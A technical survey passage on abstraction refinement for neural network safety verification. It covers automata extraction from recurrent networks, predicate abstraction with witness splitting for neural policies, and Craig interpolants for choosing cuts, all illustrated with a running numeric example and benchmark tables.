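If we cut halfway between the two states, at 4.75, the path disappears and the lower piece is an invariant. If we cut at the witness, the lower piece is [2,7), which still contains states that step into U, such as 6.5. If 6.5 is the next witness, we cut there, and then perhaps at 6.4. The witnesses can keep approaching 6.375 without reaching it, so cutting at the witness doesn't guarantee even eventual progress on continuous states.

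Cutting halfway between the two states can also miss the gap. With a reached state of 2.9 and a witness of 9.9, the cut is at 6.4, which leaves [6.375, 6.4) in the lower piece. The next witness must come from that interval, so the next cut is at about 4.64 and removes the path.

The same thing happens whenever the reached and failure-leading states form two intervals with a gap between them. A halfway cut that misses the gap lands inside one of the intervals, so one piece still contains both kinds of state. The cut at least halves the distance from the other interval to the end of that piece. This distance is never smaller than the gap, so only finitely many cuts can miss the gap. In higher dimensions, the two states also determine the direction of the cut, and an unlucky pair can give a poor direction.

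### How a conflict arises in a recurrent network

An early use of this rule was on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. For each symbol, the network computes a new hidden state (a vector of numbers) from the previous hidden state and that symbol. This makes it a learned dynamics model whose inputs are the symbols.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) turns a network that accepts or rejects sequences into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and one transition per symbol from each state. The aim is to find out what the network has learned, not to prove it safe, but the method also groups continuous states into cells and splits a cell when it turns out to be too coarse.

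Weiss and colleagues use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton through queries. Most queries are about whether a particular word is accepted, and running the network gives the answer. Occasionally, L* also produces a complete automaton that must be checked for correctness. To check it, Weiss and colleagues build a second automaton from the cells and explore the two together.

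1. Start from the network's initial hidden state and the proposed automaton's initial state, and follow every symbol in both.
2. In each new cell, keep the first hidden state found there and use it alone to compute the cell's transitions. Record the proposed automaton's current state next to the cell.
3. If the network and the proposed automaton disagree about a word along the way, return that word to L* as a counterexample.
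4. If the search comes back to a cell while the proposed automaton is in a different state from the recorded one, stop and resolve the conflict.

Weiss and colleagues call the situation in step 4 a clustering conflict. Two words, w₁ and w₂, lead to the same cell but to different states of the automaton that L* proposes. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so there is a continuation s that leads to acceptance from one of these states and rejection from the other. The proposed automaton therefore accepts only one of w₁s and w₂s. The automaton built from the cells accepts both or neither, because w₁ and w₂ arrive in the same cell, so at least one of the automata must be wrong.

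The network is then run on w₁s and w₂s. If its output for either word differs from the proposed automaton's, that word goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the network gives different outputs for the two words, so the hidden states it reaches after w₁ and w₂ need separate cells.

For example, suppose the network accepts every word that doesn't contain 000. It accepts both 0 and 00, so their hidden states might share a cell. But if we add another 0 to each, the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, so the continuation 0 distinguishes the two hidden states.

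### Splitting the cell with a support vector machine

Let h be the hidden state that triggered the conflict, and H the set of hidden states that the search had already found in the same cell. Weiss and colleagues separate h from H with a support vector machine that uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The machine gives each state x the score

b + Σᵢ aᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where the xᵢ are the states in the conflict, the weight aᵢ is positive for h and negative or zero for the states in H, and γ is 1 divided by the number of dimensions. Each term is a bump centred on one of these states, and the cut runs where the score is zero. Training makes the margin between the two sides as wide as possible, so the region around h has room for other states that behave like it.

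With only one state on each side, the two weights are equal and opposite and b is zero, so the cut is the set of points equally far from both states. For 2.5 and 7 in the running example, the cut is at 4.75. When H contains several states, the cut can curve around h. A curved cell works for finding which cell a state is in, but it would be harder to use in a safety proof, because the linear programs that decide whether an edge exists need cells with flat sides.

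Each refinement adds exactly one cell, because the new classifier applies only to the cell where the conflict arose. Weiss and colleagues store the splits in a decision tree, with a classifier at each branching point and a cell at each leaf. If a classifier doesn't separate h from every state in H, it still separates h from at least one of them, and later conflicts can trigger more splits.

The number of new cells therefore doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, unlike in the older fixed-grid method that Omlin and Giles introduced in 1996. The grid divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, so n units give qⁿ cells. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 units. With 50 units, even two intervals per unit give 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The search visits only the reachable cells, but there can still be far too many of them, and the grid cannot be made finer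 only where more detail is needed.

Starting from one cell and adding one at a time can also end the process too early, because the first cells may be so coarse that they match a tiny, wrong automaton. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first refinement much larger. They find the d dimensions in which h differs most from the mean of H, and cut the whole space halfway between the two values in each. They used d = 10, which gives up to 1,024 cells. They also give L* one accepted and one rejected word to check each automaton against.

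### How well the extraction works

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over the symbols 0 and 1. They extracted the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds. A harder test used balanced parentheses mixed with letters, which no finite automaton can recognize to unlimited depth. In 400 seconds, the method extracted automata that agreed with the two networks on 99.98% of their training words and handled parentheses nested eight deep. With counterexamples drawn from random words instead, L* produced automata with 87.12% and 94.19% agreement that handled nesting only two and three deep.

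The counterexamples also exposed mistakes in the networks. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified every word correctly in its training set of 40,000 and test set of 2,000, yet it accepted "25.net".

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in an extended version of the paper with the same title, trained 180 networks on 30 randomly generated automata. They compared their method with a grid of two intervals per unit and with k-means clustering, which groups sampled hidden states by distance. The table shows averages over ten networks of each type. GRU and LSTM are two common recurrent network designs. Accuracy means agreement with the network on random words of length 100.

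| Networks | Method | Time (s) | States in the automaton | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units, 5-state targets | L* with refinement | 6.8 | 10.8 | 100% |
| | Grid | 100.2 | 16,868 | 100% |
| | k-means | 48.9 | 4.5 | 85% |
| LSTM, 500 units, 10-state targets | L* with refinement | 16.3 | 10.0 | 100% |
| | Grid | 502.8 | 64,720 | no words covered |
| | k-means | 251.0 | 11.6 | 89% |
| GRU, 50 units, 10-state targets | L* with refinement | 29.1 | 76.2 | 92% |
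| | Grid | 500.4 | 100,417 | 99% of the 27% covered |
| | k-means | 28.0 | 12.4 | 84% |

The grid ran out of time in the last two groups, so its automata lacked transitions for many words. On GRU networks trained on smaller automata, k-means did about as well as refinement.

These results are weaker evidence for the support-vector cuts than they seem. The automaton sizes in the refinement rows are the sizes of the automata that L* proposed, not the number of cells. In a separate test on 40 poorly trained networks, refinement ended with an average of between 1,029 and 1,035 cells. If the first split produced all 1,024 of its cells, the support-vector cuts added only about 5 to 11 on average.

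When Weiss and colleagues reduced the first split to a single dimension and removed the random words they had used as extra checks, accuracy usually fell to between 54% and 75%. L*'s first proposal was often accepted at once. Because the experiment made both changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed, but the one-cell cuts weren't enough without the larger first split and the random words.

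The automata built directly from the cells were also much less accurate than L*'s proposals, so the cells were useful mainly for finding counterexamples. For the poorly trained LSTM networks with 50 units, L*'s automaton agreed with the network on about 85% of words after 50 seconds, and the automaton built from the cells agreed on about 66%. With 1,000 seconds, L*'s automaton reached about 90%, while the one built from the cells stayed at about 66%.

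### Why the extracted automaton cannot prove safety

The automaton built from the cells is not a sound over-approximation of the network, because each cell takes its transitions from one hidden state, and other states in the cell may lead to other cells. If we treated the running example this way and chose 2.5 to represent B, the only edge from B would lead back to B, since f(2.5) = 3.25. The graph would contain no path to U, even if the initial set also included 7, whose successor is in U.

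Weiss and colleagues check every counterexample and every split against the network, so they never split a cell without a concrete reason. But as they point out, agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either matches the network. For a safety proof, we could keep their way of choosing cuts, but we would have to compute the edges from all the states in each cell.

### What later extraction methods changed

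Some later methods replaced the cells. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) extracts automata that output numbers instead of accepting or rejecting. It fits a regression from hidden states to states of the proposed automaton, and refines this map while searching for words on which the network's and automaton's outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) starts from a property to check and combines model checking with testing, so it doesn't need a partition of the hidden states.

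Transformers don't pass a single hidden state from one symbol to the next. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) instead uses the network's internal representation of the whole input so far, then applies L*. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) also applies query learning to transformers.

Other methods start with too many states and merge them. One such method arranges example words in a tree and merges two nodes only if their hidden states are within a set distance of each other. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends this method to infinite alphabets, such as floating-point inputs. The distance limit has the same weakness as a fixed grid, because two nearby hidden states can still have different futures.

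*DeepDFA* (2024) uses gradient descent to train a model that is itself an automaton. This avoids extraction, so no mismatch can arise between the network and its abstraction. The method learned automata with up to 30 states. It helps if we are free to choose the model, but not if we have to check an existing network.

### When a policy picks another action

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, use individual states to choose cuts while keeping the abstraction sound. The policy is a ReLU network that picks an action in each state, and the environment's response to every action is known. The state variables are integers in fixed ranges. Each action has a condition for when it is available and linear formulas for the new values of the variables. An action can have several outcomes, and the proof has to cover all of them.

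Predicates define the cells. To decide whether an edge exists between two cells, the analysis uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. Here it searches for a state in the first cell where the policy picks the right action and that action leads to the second cell. This query needs one copy of the network. Checking a whole path of n steps exactly would need n copies in one query, which quickly becomes too hard to solve, so Vinzent and colleagues avoid it.

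A path can also be spurious because of the policy, which chooses the actions. The environment may allow every step, but at some point the policy chooses a different action from the one on the path.

We can write the running example in this form with two actions. Coasting moves x to 2 + 0.5x, and pushing moves it to 2 + 0.5x + 3.5·|x − 5|. If the policy coasts below 5 and pushes at 5 and above, the next state is exactly f(x). The environment allows a trajectory to coast from 1 to 2.5 and then push to 12, which is unsafe, but the policy coasts at 2.5, so it never follows this trajectory. The edge from B to U exists because the policy pushes at other states in B, such as 7.

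The method refines a path as follows.

1. Ignore the policy and ask the solver whether the path's actions could lead from an initial state to an unsafe one. If they couldn't, find the first condition that no trajectory can meet, and add predicates for it.
2. If they could, take the concrete path that the solver returns and run the policy on each of its states. If the policy always picks the required action, the failure is real.
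3. Otherwise, take the first state s where the policy picks another action. Add predicates that separate s from other states in its cell, then rebuild the abstraction.

Step 2 tests only one concrete path, so the method would miss any real failure on another path with the same actions in this round. Later rounds can still find it.

### Concretization exclusion and witness splitting

Vinzent and colleagues compare two ways to choose the predicates in step 3. Concretization exclusion separates s from every other state. For each variable v, it adds the predicates v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1, where s(v) is the variable's value in s. Witness splitting separates s only from the witness s_w, the state where the policy does pick the required action. It compares the two states one variable at a time:

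- If s(v) is less than s_w(v), it adds v < s_w(v).
- If s(v) is greater than s_w(v), it adds v > s_w(v).
- If the values are equal, it adds nothing.

For example, let s be (3, 8) and s_w be (6, 8). Concretization exclusion adds four predicates: the first variable is at most 2, the first is at least 4, the second is at most 7, and the second is at least 9. Witness splitting adds one, that the first variable is below 6.

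All these predicates describe boxes. The policy's decision boundary, where it switches actions, usually has a more complicated shape. Vinzent and colleagues chose boxes because they are easy to compute with, and left a precise description of the boundary to future work.

### Carrying the cut back along the path

Cutting the failing cell may not be enough to remove a spurious path. The path A→[2,3.4)→[3.4,10)→U remained after the cut at 3.6 because states from 3.2 upwards in the previous cell still step into the upper piece.

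Vinzent and colleagues avoid this problem by adding weakest preconditions. For each new predicate, they work out what must hold one step earlier for the predicate to be true now, and repeat this back to the start of the path. Each step only substitutes the action's formula into the predicate and doesn't involve the network. In the example, the predicate is x < 3.6 and the previous action is coasting. One step earlier we need 2 + 0.5x < 3.6, or x < 3.2. One step before that we need 2 + 0.5x < 3.2, or x < 2.4.

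The cut at 3.2 divides the previous cell exactly where it had to be divided. All the states that arrive from A are below 3.2 and coast to states below 3.6, so the false path disappears. A longer false path replaces it, through [2.4,3.2) and [3.2,3.4). The drawback of tracing the predicate back is that a path with i steps before the disagreement can turn each new predicate into i + 1 predicates, each of which applies to the whole state space.

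### Why finitely many states are needed

Vinzent and colleagues prove that their method is complete, meaning that after finitely many rounds it either finds a real failure or proves the policy safe. In the proof, they show that every round separates at least two states that used to share a cell.

To see why, take a path on which the policy disagrees at step i. Each edge of the abstract path has a witness. Each witness's successor lies in the same cell as the next witness but is usually a different state. Let φ be the new condition, which is true at s and false at the witness in the same cell.

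Before refinement, a witness's successor shares a cell with the next witness. If the refined abstraction puts these two states in different cells, it has separated them.

Suppose none of these pairs has been separated. The weakest preconditions then propagate the value false for φ from the last witness back to the first. Along the concrete path, they propagate the value true from s back to the initial state. The initial state and the first witness, which were in the same cell, now differ on a predicate, so the refinement has separated them.

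Either way, the number of nonempty cells goes up in every round. The variables are integers in fixed ranges, so there are finitely many states and the process must end, as it does for circuits. The same applies to standard refinement in step 1.

This guarantees progress eventually, but not in one step, and it gives no useful limit on the number of rounds. If we restricted B in the running example to multiples of 0.001, it would contain 3,625 states that lead to failure, and cutting at the witness might remove them from the lower piece one at a time.

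The termination argument fails for continuous states. The cuts at 7, 6.5 and 6.4 each separate states that shared a cell, but the sequence can continue forever. Concretization exclusion has another problem, because s has no nearest neighbours to cut at. Vinzent and colleagues say that their approach can in principle handle continuous states, but it would need a different proof of termination, perhaps one based on a gap between the two sets.

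### Which of the two rules works better

Vinzent and colleagues tested both rules on 27 problems, with a limit of 12 hours each. The policies had to stack blocks, slide the tiles of an 8-puzzle, or drive a truck that delivers packages over a bridge. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Some policies accounted for the cost of moves.

Witness splitting solved 20 problems and concretization exclusion solved 17. Exclusion was faster on 11 problems, mostly easier ones. The table shows some of the running times in seconds.

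| Problem | Neurons per layer | Witness splitting | Concretization exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs ignored | 64 | 81.9 | 53.5 |
| 6 blocks, costs ignored | 64 | 5,934 | 1,148 |
| 6 blocks, costs considered | 16 | 2,413 | 27,314 |
| 6 blocks, costs considered | 32 | 1,324 | no result |
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | 64 | 42,286 | no result |
| Truck | 16 | 1.3 | 335.4 |

On most problems, the choice between the two rules affected only a minority of the refinements. For example, only 12 of the 66 rounds for the 8-puzzle policy in the table dealt with a policy that picked another action. The truck problems are a better test because almost all their refinements were of this kind. Witness splitting was faster on all three, by factors of about 6 to more than 400. These policies were all unsafe, so the test measures how quickly each rule leads to a real failure, not how well it helps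 in proving that a policy is safe.

Of the 20 problems that witness splitting solved, 14 were safe and 6 unsafe. Vinzent and colleagues also encoded the policies for nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker. nuXmv found all six failures, sometimes much faster than witness splitting, but did not prove any policy safe.

The practical limit was about 80 predicates, although witness splitting solved two 8-puzzle problems with 123 and 128. Part of the success came from the order in which the method searched for paths. It started with cells whose predicates were most like those of an unsafe state, and it solved seven fewer problems without this heuristic.

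### Aiming the cuts at the decision boundary

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable on which the two states differ, even those that don't affect the policy's choice. It also cuts at the witness, which may be far from the decision boundary. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to improve both the choice of variables and the position of the cut.

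To select variables, the method starts at the witness and moves towards s. Let ε, from 0 to 1, be a fraction of the distance between the two states. A set of variables is irrelevant for a given ε if the policy's action stays the same whenever those variables change by up to that fraction, in any combination, and the others stay fixed.

The method builds an irrelevant set of variables by considering them in order of increasing effect on the network's outputs. It adds a variable whenever a network verifier can prove that the enlarged set is still irrelevant. The remaining variables are the relevant ones. A binary search then finds, to within 0.05, the smallest ε for which at least one variable is relevant.

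This ε also estimates how far away the decision boundary is, so it suggests a place to cut. In the running example, with a witness of 7 and a reached state of 2.5, the policy changes its action at 5. This is 2/4.5, or about 44%, of the way from the witness. Vinzent and colleagues compared three cut points:

| Cut point | Position in the example | Effect on A→B→U |
|---|---|---|
| At the witness | 7 | path remains |
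| Midway between the two states | 4.75 | path removed, proof complete |
| At the estimated boundary | about 5 | path removed, proof complete |

The experiments didn't show the same advantage. Vinzent and colleagues tested seven configurations on 18 block and puzzle problems. Two cut every differing variable, one at the witness and the other midway. Three cut only the relevant variables, each at a different one of the three cut points. One made a midway cut on only the variable to which the network was most sensitive. The last chose both the variables and the cut points at random. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds, because the results depend on which false paths and witnesses the search happens to find.

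Of the 18 problems, 16 were solved by at least one configuration. The configurations with relevant variables had the best mean time on seven, those with all variables on five, the sensitivity rule on three and random choice on one. On nine problems, every configuration, including random choice, had a time of the same order of magnitude as the best. The times also varied widely between seeds. For every configuration, the standard deviation was of the same order as the mean on at least eight problems.

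Cutting at the witness was the most consistent choice. With all variables, it beat the midway cut on 11 problems, although Vinzent and colleagues had expected that it might take many small steps to reach the boundary. One possible reason is that the policy is known to pick the required action at the witness, whereas nothing is known about a point further along. The small size of the problems may also matter. A tile in an 8-puzzle has only nine possible positions, so a cut at the witness is never many steps from the boundary.

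Selecting variables reduced the number of predicates added when the policy picked another action. On one problem with eight blocks, the average fell from 27 to 11. But the total stayed at 62, because other refinements added more, and the average number of rounds rose from 36 to 52. The effect on running time varied. For cost-aware policies with 32 neurons per layer, selection took about a quarter of the time on six blocks but about seven times as long on four.

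Vinzent and colleagues call the results highly inconclusive. They suggest the times vary so much because the solvers choose the witnesses and may return any state that meets the conditions. They also take the good performance of random choice as a sign that the test problems are too small to show the benefit of better cuts. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't rule out a simpler one, that the decision boundary is often the wrong place to cut. A cut there separates states by the policy's next action, but a proof has to separate them by where they eventually lead.

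*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) checks whether the probability of failure stays below a given limit. It still uses witness splitting when the policy rules out a single path. Several paths may each be possible, but only from different initial states, so their probabilities can't be added together. When this happens, the method takes an initial state for each path and cuts between these states' values in every variable.

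## Taking the cut from a proof that the path is impossible

Two states can show that a cell has to be split, but they give little guidance on where to split it. A proof that a false path is impossible has to cover every state on the path, so it contains enough information to choose cuts that work for all of them.

In the running example, the false path is A→B→U. Let x₀ be the starting state, x₁ = f(x₀) and x₂ = f(x₁). The path is impossible because two groups of conditions contradict each other:

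- First part: x₀ is in A, and x₁ = f(x₀).
- Second part: x₁ is in B, x₂ = f(x₁), and x₂ is in U.

The first part implies x₁ < 3 and the second implies x₁ ≥ 6.375. A condition such as x₁ < 4 follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and contains only x₁, the one variable they share. A condition with these three properties is called a Craig interpolant, after the logician William Craig, who proved in 1957 that one exists for any two contradictory formulas of first-order logic. Here, x₁ < c is an interpolant exactly when c lies between 3 and 6.375, and the same values of c give the cuts that remove the path.

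A longer path needs one condition for each step along the way. For the path P₀→P₁→…→Pₘ, a sequence of interpolants is a list of conditions I₁, …, Iₘ₋₁ such that:

1. Any step from an initial state in P₀ into P₁ lands where I₁ holds.
2. Any step from a state in Pᵢ where Iᵢ holds into Pᵢ₊₁ lands where Iᵢ₊₁ holds.
3. No state in Pₘ₋₁ where Iₘ₋₁ holds steps into Pₘ.

### Interpolants in software model checking

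*Abstractions from proofs* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2004) used interpolants to find new predicates for C programs. When the model checker, Blast, finds a false path, a theorem prover proves that the path is impossible. Blast extracts interpolants from that proof and adds the basic conditions in them to its list of predicates. With this method, Blast could check programs with more than 130,000 lines of code, which was impossible with methods whose abstractions kept more unnecessary detail.

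*Lazy Abstraction with Interpolants* (McMillan, 2006) goes further and doesn't compute abstract transitions. The method unfolds the program into a tree of paths and labels each point in the tree with an interpolant. One example is a loop that must never take a lock it already holds. The program starts by setting the variable L to 0, which means the lock is free. The shortest path to an error is impossible because L = 0 at the top of the loop. On a second path, which goes once round the loop and releases the lock, the interpolant at the top is again L = 0. This label implies the earlier label at the same place in the program, so the search doesn't need to continue from there.

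On device drivers, this was up to two orders of magnitude faster than predicate abstraction in Blast. It could also save a lot of time on learned dynamics, where every abstract transition requires a bound on the network.

### Why a full sequence removes the path

When all edges are exact, a full sequence of interpolants gives one-step progress, because one refinement removes the whole path. The refinement splits each cell Pᵢ on the path into the states where Iᵢ holds and those where it doesn't, and separates the initial states in P₀ from any others. By the first property, edges from the initial piece into P₁ lead only to pieces where I₁ holds. By the second, edges from those pieces into P₂ lead only to pieces where I₂ holds, and so on. By the third, the pieces of Pₘ₋₁ reached this way have no edge to Pₘ.

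Separating the reached states from those that lead to failure in the failing cell alone doesn't guarantee that the spurious path is eliminated. For example, the path A→[2,3.4)→[3.4,10)→U remained after a cut at 3.6 and was eliminated only when the cut at 3.2, derived from a weakest precondition, was added. The conditions x₁ < 3.2 and x₂ < 3.6 form a sequence of interpolants. Another valid sequence is x₁ < 4 and x₂ < 4, which cuts only the failing cell and also completes the proof.

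Conversely, if a refinement removes the path, let Iᵢ be the union of the pieces of Pᵢ that the refined graph can still reach by following the path. These Iᵢ satisfy all three properties. *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) proves that, in predicate abstraction, a set of predicates rules out a path if and only if we can build a sequence of interpolants from it. Every successful set of cuts therefore contains interpolants, whatever rule produced it, and the rules differ in which interpolants they produce.

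Imprecise abstract transitions break the guarantee here too. Microsoft's Slam, a model checker for C programs, computed its abstract transitions with a prover built for speed rather than precision. *Refining Approximations in Software Predicate Abstraction* (2004) explains that Slam could generate predicates that ruled out a path, rebuild the abstraction and find the same path again. The predicates were sufficient, but the transitions were too imprecise to exclude the path. Jhala and McMillan (2007) address this by using interpolants to tighten the approximate transition relation itself.

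### Linear interpolants for a ReLU network

To encode a path through learned dynamics, we write one copy of the network for each step. The copies have the same weights but separate variables, because a neuron can be off at one step and on at the next. A neuron with input z and output h is either off, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or on, with z ≥ 0 and h = z. If the cells are polyhedra and any physics in f is affine, fixing one of these cases for every neuron at every step turns the path into a system of linear inequalities.

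Farkas' lemma then provides the interpolant. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma guarantees that we can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. A linear-programming solver finds these multipliers, which can have either sign for equations.

In the running example, suppose the neuron is off in the first step and on in the second. These multipliers work:

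| Condition | Part | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ < 2 | first | 2 |
| x₁ = 2 + 0.5x₀ | first | 4 |
| x₂ = 4x₁ − 15.5 | second | 1 |
| x₂ ≥ 10 | second | 1 |

The first part adds up to 4x₁ < 12, and the second to 4x₁ ≥ 25.5. The sum of the first part is always an interpolant. Variables that occur only in the first part, such as x₀ and the neurons of that step, must cancel within it because nothing in the second part could cancel them. This leaves only the shared state, so the cut never contains a hidden neuron.

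The two sums miss each other by 13.5, and the cut can go anywhere in between:

4x₁ < 12 + 13.5t, with t from 0 to 1.

The cut moves from 3 at t = 0 to 6.375 at t = 1. At t = 0.5 it is at 4.6875, the middle of the gap between reached and failure-leading states. The cuts that complete the proof range from 4 to 31/6, which corresponds to t from about 0.30 to 0.64. For a path with more steps, one set of multipliers gives the whole sequence, because adding up the conditions for the first i steps gives Iᵢ.

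### Combining the activation patterns

The calculation above covers only one combination of activation patterns, and the proof has to cover them all.

| First step | Second step | Why it is impossible | Interpolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | x₁ < 3, but x₁ ≥ 6.375 | x₁ < 3 |
| off | off | x₁ ≤ 5 gives x₂ ≤ 4.5, but x₂ ≥ 10 | true |
| on | off or on | x₀ < 2, but x₀ ≥ 5 | false |

The interpolant is "true" when the second part contradicts itself, and "false" when the first part does. If Iₚq is the interpolant for pattern p in the first part and pattern q in the second, the combined interpolant is

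I = OR over p of (AND over q of Iₚq).

A state that arrives with pattern p satisfies Iₚq for every q, so it satisfies I. A state that can continue to the failure with pattern q violates Iₚq for every p, so it violates I. In the example, the formula gives (x₁ < 3 and true) or false, which simplifies to x₁ < 3. *Beautiful Interpolants* (Albarghouthi and McMillan, 2013) uses the same formula for any linear conditions that divide into cases.

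In the worst case, each of the 2^(mN) combinations for N neurons and m steps contributes its own half-space. Solvers usually rule out most combinations without listing them, but large networks can still make these queries too hard, so Vinzent and colleagues avoided them.

We can also compute the sequence of interpolants with one copy of the network at a time. First, we work forwards to bound the reached states at each step. Then we work backwards from the end of the path, looking at each step for a condition that holds on the reached states and ensures that any successor in the next cell satisfies the next interpolant. This works only if the forward bounds are tight enough to refute the path. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) works backwards in a similar way through the layers of a single network, to relax the conditions on neurons that keep a verified property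 true after retraining.

### Two sequences of cuts that never end

The strongest interpolant holds only on the reached states, and the weakest holds on every state except those that lead to failure. McMillan notes that computing strongest postconditions forwards gives the strongest, and computing weakest preconditions backwards gives the weakest. In the running example, neither ever proves the system safe.

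The strongest interpolant cuts B at 3. This removes A→B→U, but f maps [2,3) to [3,3.5), so the checker finds A→[2,3)→[3,10)→U. The strongest interpolants for this path add a cut at 3.5, which leads to a path through [3,3.5). This continues, with each new cut at f(c), where c is the previous cut.

The weakest interpolant cuts B at 6.375. The piece [2,6.375) still has an edge to [6.375,10), which has an edge to U. A state has to be below 5.469 to stay below 6.375 after the next step, so the next cut is at 5.469. Each new cut is at the point that f maps to the previous cut.

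| Refinement | Strongest interpolants | Weakest interpolants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.375 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.469 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 5.242 |
| 4 | 3.875 | 5.186 |
| k | 4 − 2^(1−k) | 31/6 + (29/24)·4^(1−k) |

Every cut removes the path that prompted it but leaves another that is one cell longer. The first sequence of cuts approaches 4 from below and the second approaches 31/6 from above, so neither enters the interval between these limits, where any single cut would finish the proof. Both rules make one-step progress every time, with exact edges and exact interpolants.

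The heuristic of Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues also cuts at 3, so it would follow the first sequence forever. The weakest preconditions in policy verification would follow the second sequence if the states were not limited to finitely many integers.

Jhala and McMillan show the same problem in a short program. It copies i to x and j to y, then subtracts 1 from both x and y until x is 0. If i equals j, then y should also be 0 at the end. Ruling out a false path that skips the loop adds predicates such as x = 0 and i = 0. A path that goes round the loop once adds x = 1 and i = 1, a path that goes round twice adds x = 2 and i = 2, and so on without end. The proof needs only the predicates i = j, x = 0 and x = y. But each refinement rules out one path using constants specific to its length, and does not add the relation between x and y that holds for every length.

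### Restricting the predicates

To prevent this, Jhala and McMillan limit which predicates an interpolant may contain. They define finite languages L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, where each contains the one before it and every possible predicate eventually appears in one of them.

1. Start with L₀ and no predicates.
2. Build the abstraction. If it has no path to failure, the system is safe.
3. Otherwise, look for a sequence of interpolants for the path in the current language. If there is one, add its predicates and return to step 2.
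4. If there is none, move on to the next language and return to step 2.

In the running example, let L₀ contain the predicates x < c for whole numbers c from 0 to 10. The strongest interpolants first cut at 3. For the next path they would cut at 3.5, but c must be a whole number, so the strongest condition available is x < 4, which completes the proof. The weakest interpolants would first cut at 6.375, which is rounded down to 6. They would next cut at 5.375, the point that f maps to 6. Rounding this down to 5 also completes the proof. Both sequences succeed after two cuts because rounding moves them into the window.

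The procedure is guaranteed to terminate if some finite set of predicates is enough to prove safety. Suppose these predicates all belong to Lₘ. Then every false path has a sequence of interpolants in Lₘ, so the procedure never goes beyond that language. Each round either adds a new predicate or moves to the next language, and Lₘ has finitely many predicates, so the number of rounds is finite. The proof assumes that the edges are exact for the chosen predicates, and that the prover finds restricted interpolants whenever they exist and detects when none exist.

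For continuous states, the guarantee covers every system with a bounded invariant that has no unsafe states and contains both its image under f and the initial set with some margin. As with repeated halving, some of the boxes in a fine enough grid then also form an invariant. If Lₖ allows cuts at multiples of 2^(−k), over a range that grows with k, one of the languages can express this invariant made of boxes. Unlike halving, the procedure adds only the cuts that appear in an interpolant for some false path.

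To find restricted interpolants, Jhala and McMillan give each step of the path its own prover. Neighbouring provers can exchange only facts that the current language can express. If a prover derives x ≤ y − 1 but the language doesn't allow the constant −1, the prover passes on the weaker fact x ≤ y. An analysis of learned dynamics could similarly compute a box around each image and round its sides outwards to a grid.

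Jhala and McMillan tested the method on 13 small C programs whose proofs all require a relation involving the loop counter.

| Tool | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| SatAbs (weakest preconditions) | 0 |
| Magic (weakest preconditions) | 0 |
| Blast (unrestricted interpolants) | 8 |
| Blast (restricted interpolants) | 12 |

On the five programs that unrestricted interpolants didn't solve, the constants kept growing. Restricted interpolants missed only one program, which needs a bound of 200 between two variables. That bound first appears in L₂₀₀, and the run timed out before reaching it. The order in which the languages introduce predicates therefore matters in practice, although the theorem holds for any order.

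This order would be harder to choose for a neural network. The prover handles only inequalities such as x ≤ c and x − y ≤ c, but a network's weights produce slanted boundaries with arbitrary coefficients. Jhala and McMillan say it isn't clear which restricted language would suit more general arithmetic. Whole-number cuts work in the running example because the window is wider than 1, but another model's window might not be.

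### Preferring simple interpolants

Albarghouthi and McMillan don't restrict the language. They look for interpolants with few inequalities, on the theory that a simple explanation of some cases is more likely to hold for the others.

Their example has three rectangles for the first part, arranged like a staircase, and two for the second. A standard solver returns an interpolant that follows the steps of the staircase, but the single condition x + y ≤ 4 also separates the two parts. Their method finds this condition by working on a few rectangles at a time.

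1. Take one rectangle from each part and find a half-space that separates them, such as y ≤ 2.5.
2. Ask a solver whether this condition works for all the rectangles. It doesn't, because the point (1,3) belongs to the first part.
3. Add the rectangle that contains (1,3) and look for one half-space that handles both rectangles from the first part. This gives x + y ≤ 4.
4. Check again. The condition now works for all of them.

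For a ReLU path, the rectangles would be polyhedra, one for each activation pattern. The method finds a common half-space w·x ≤ k by solving one linear program with w and k as unknowns. All the polyhedra share w and k, but each has its own Farkas multipliers, which prove that it lies on the correct side. If no single half-space works, the method divides the polyhedra into smaller groups. It doesn't minimize the number of half-spaces, because that problem is NP-complete.

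Albarghouthi and McMillan also tried separating sampled points with support vector machines. The results depended heavily on the sample, and the procedure often diverged as new points got closer and closer to the edge of a polyhedron. The witnesses at 7, 6.5 and 6.4 in the running example approach an edge in the same way. Separating whole polyhedra avoids this problem because there are only finitely many of them, so the search for any one interpolant always terminates.

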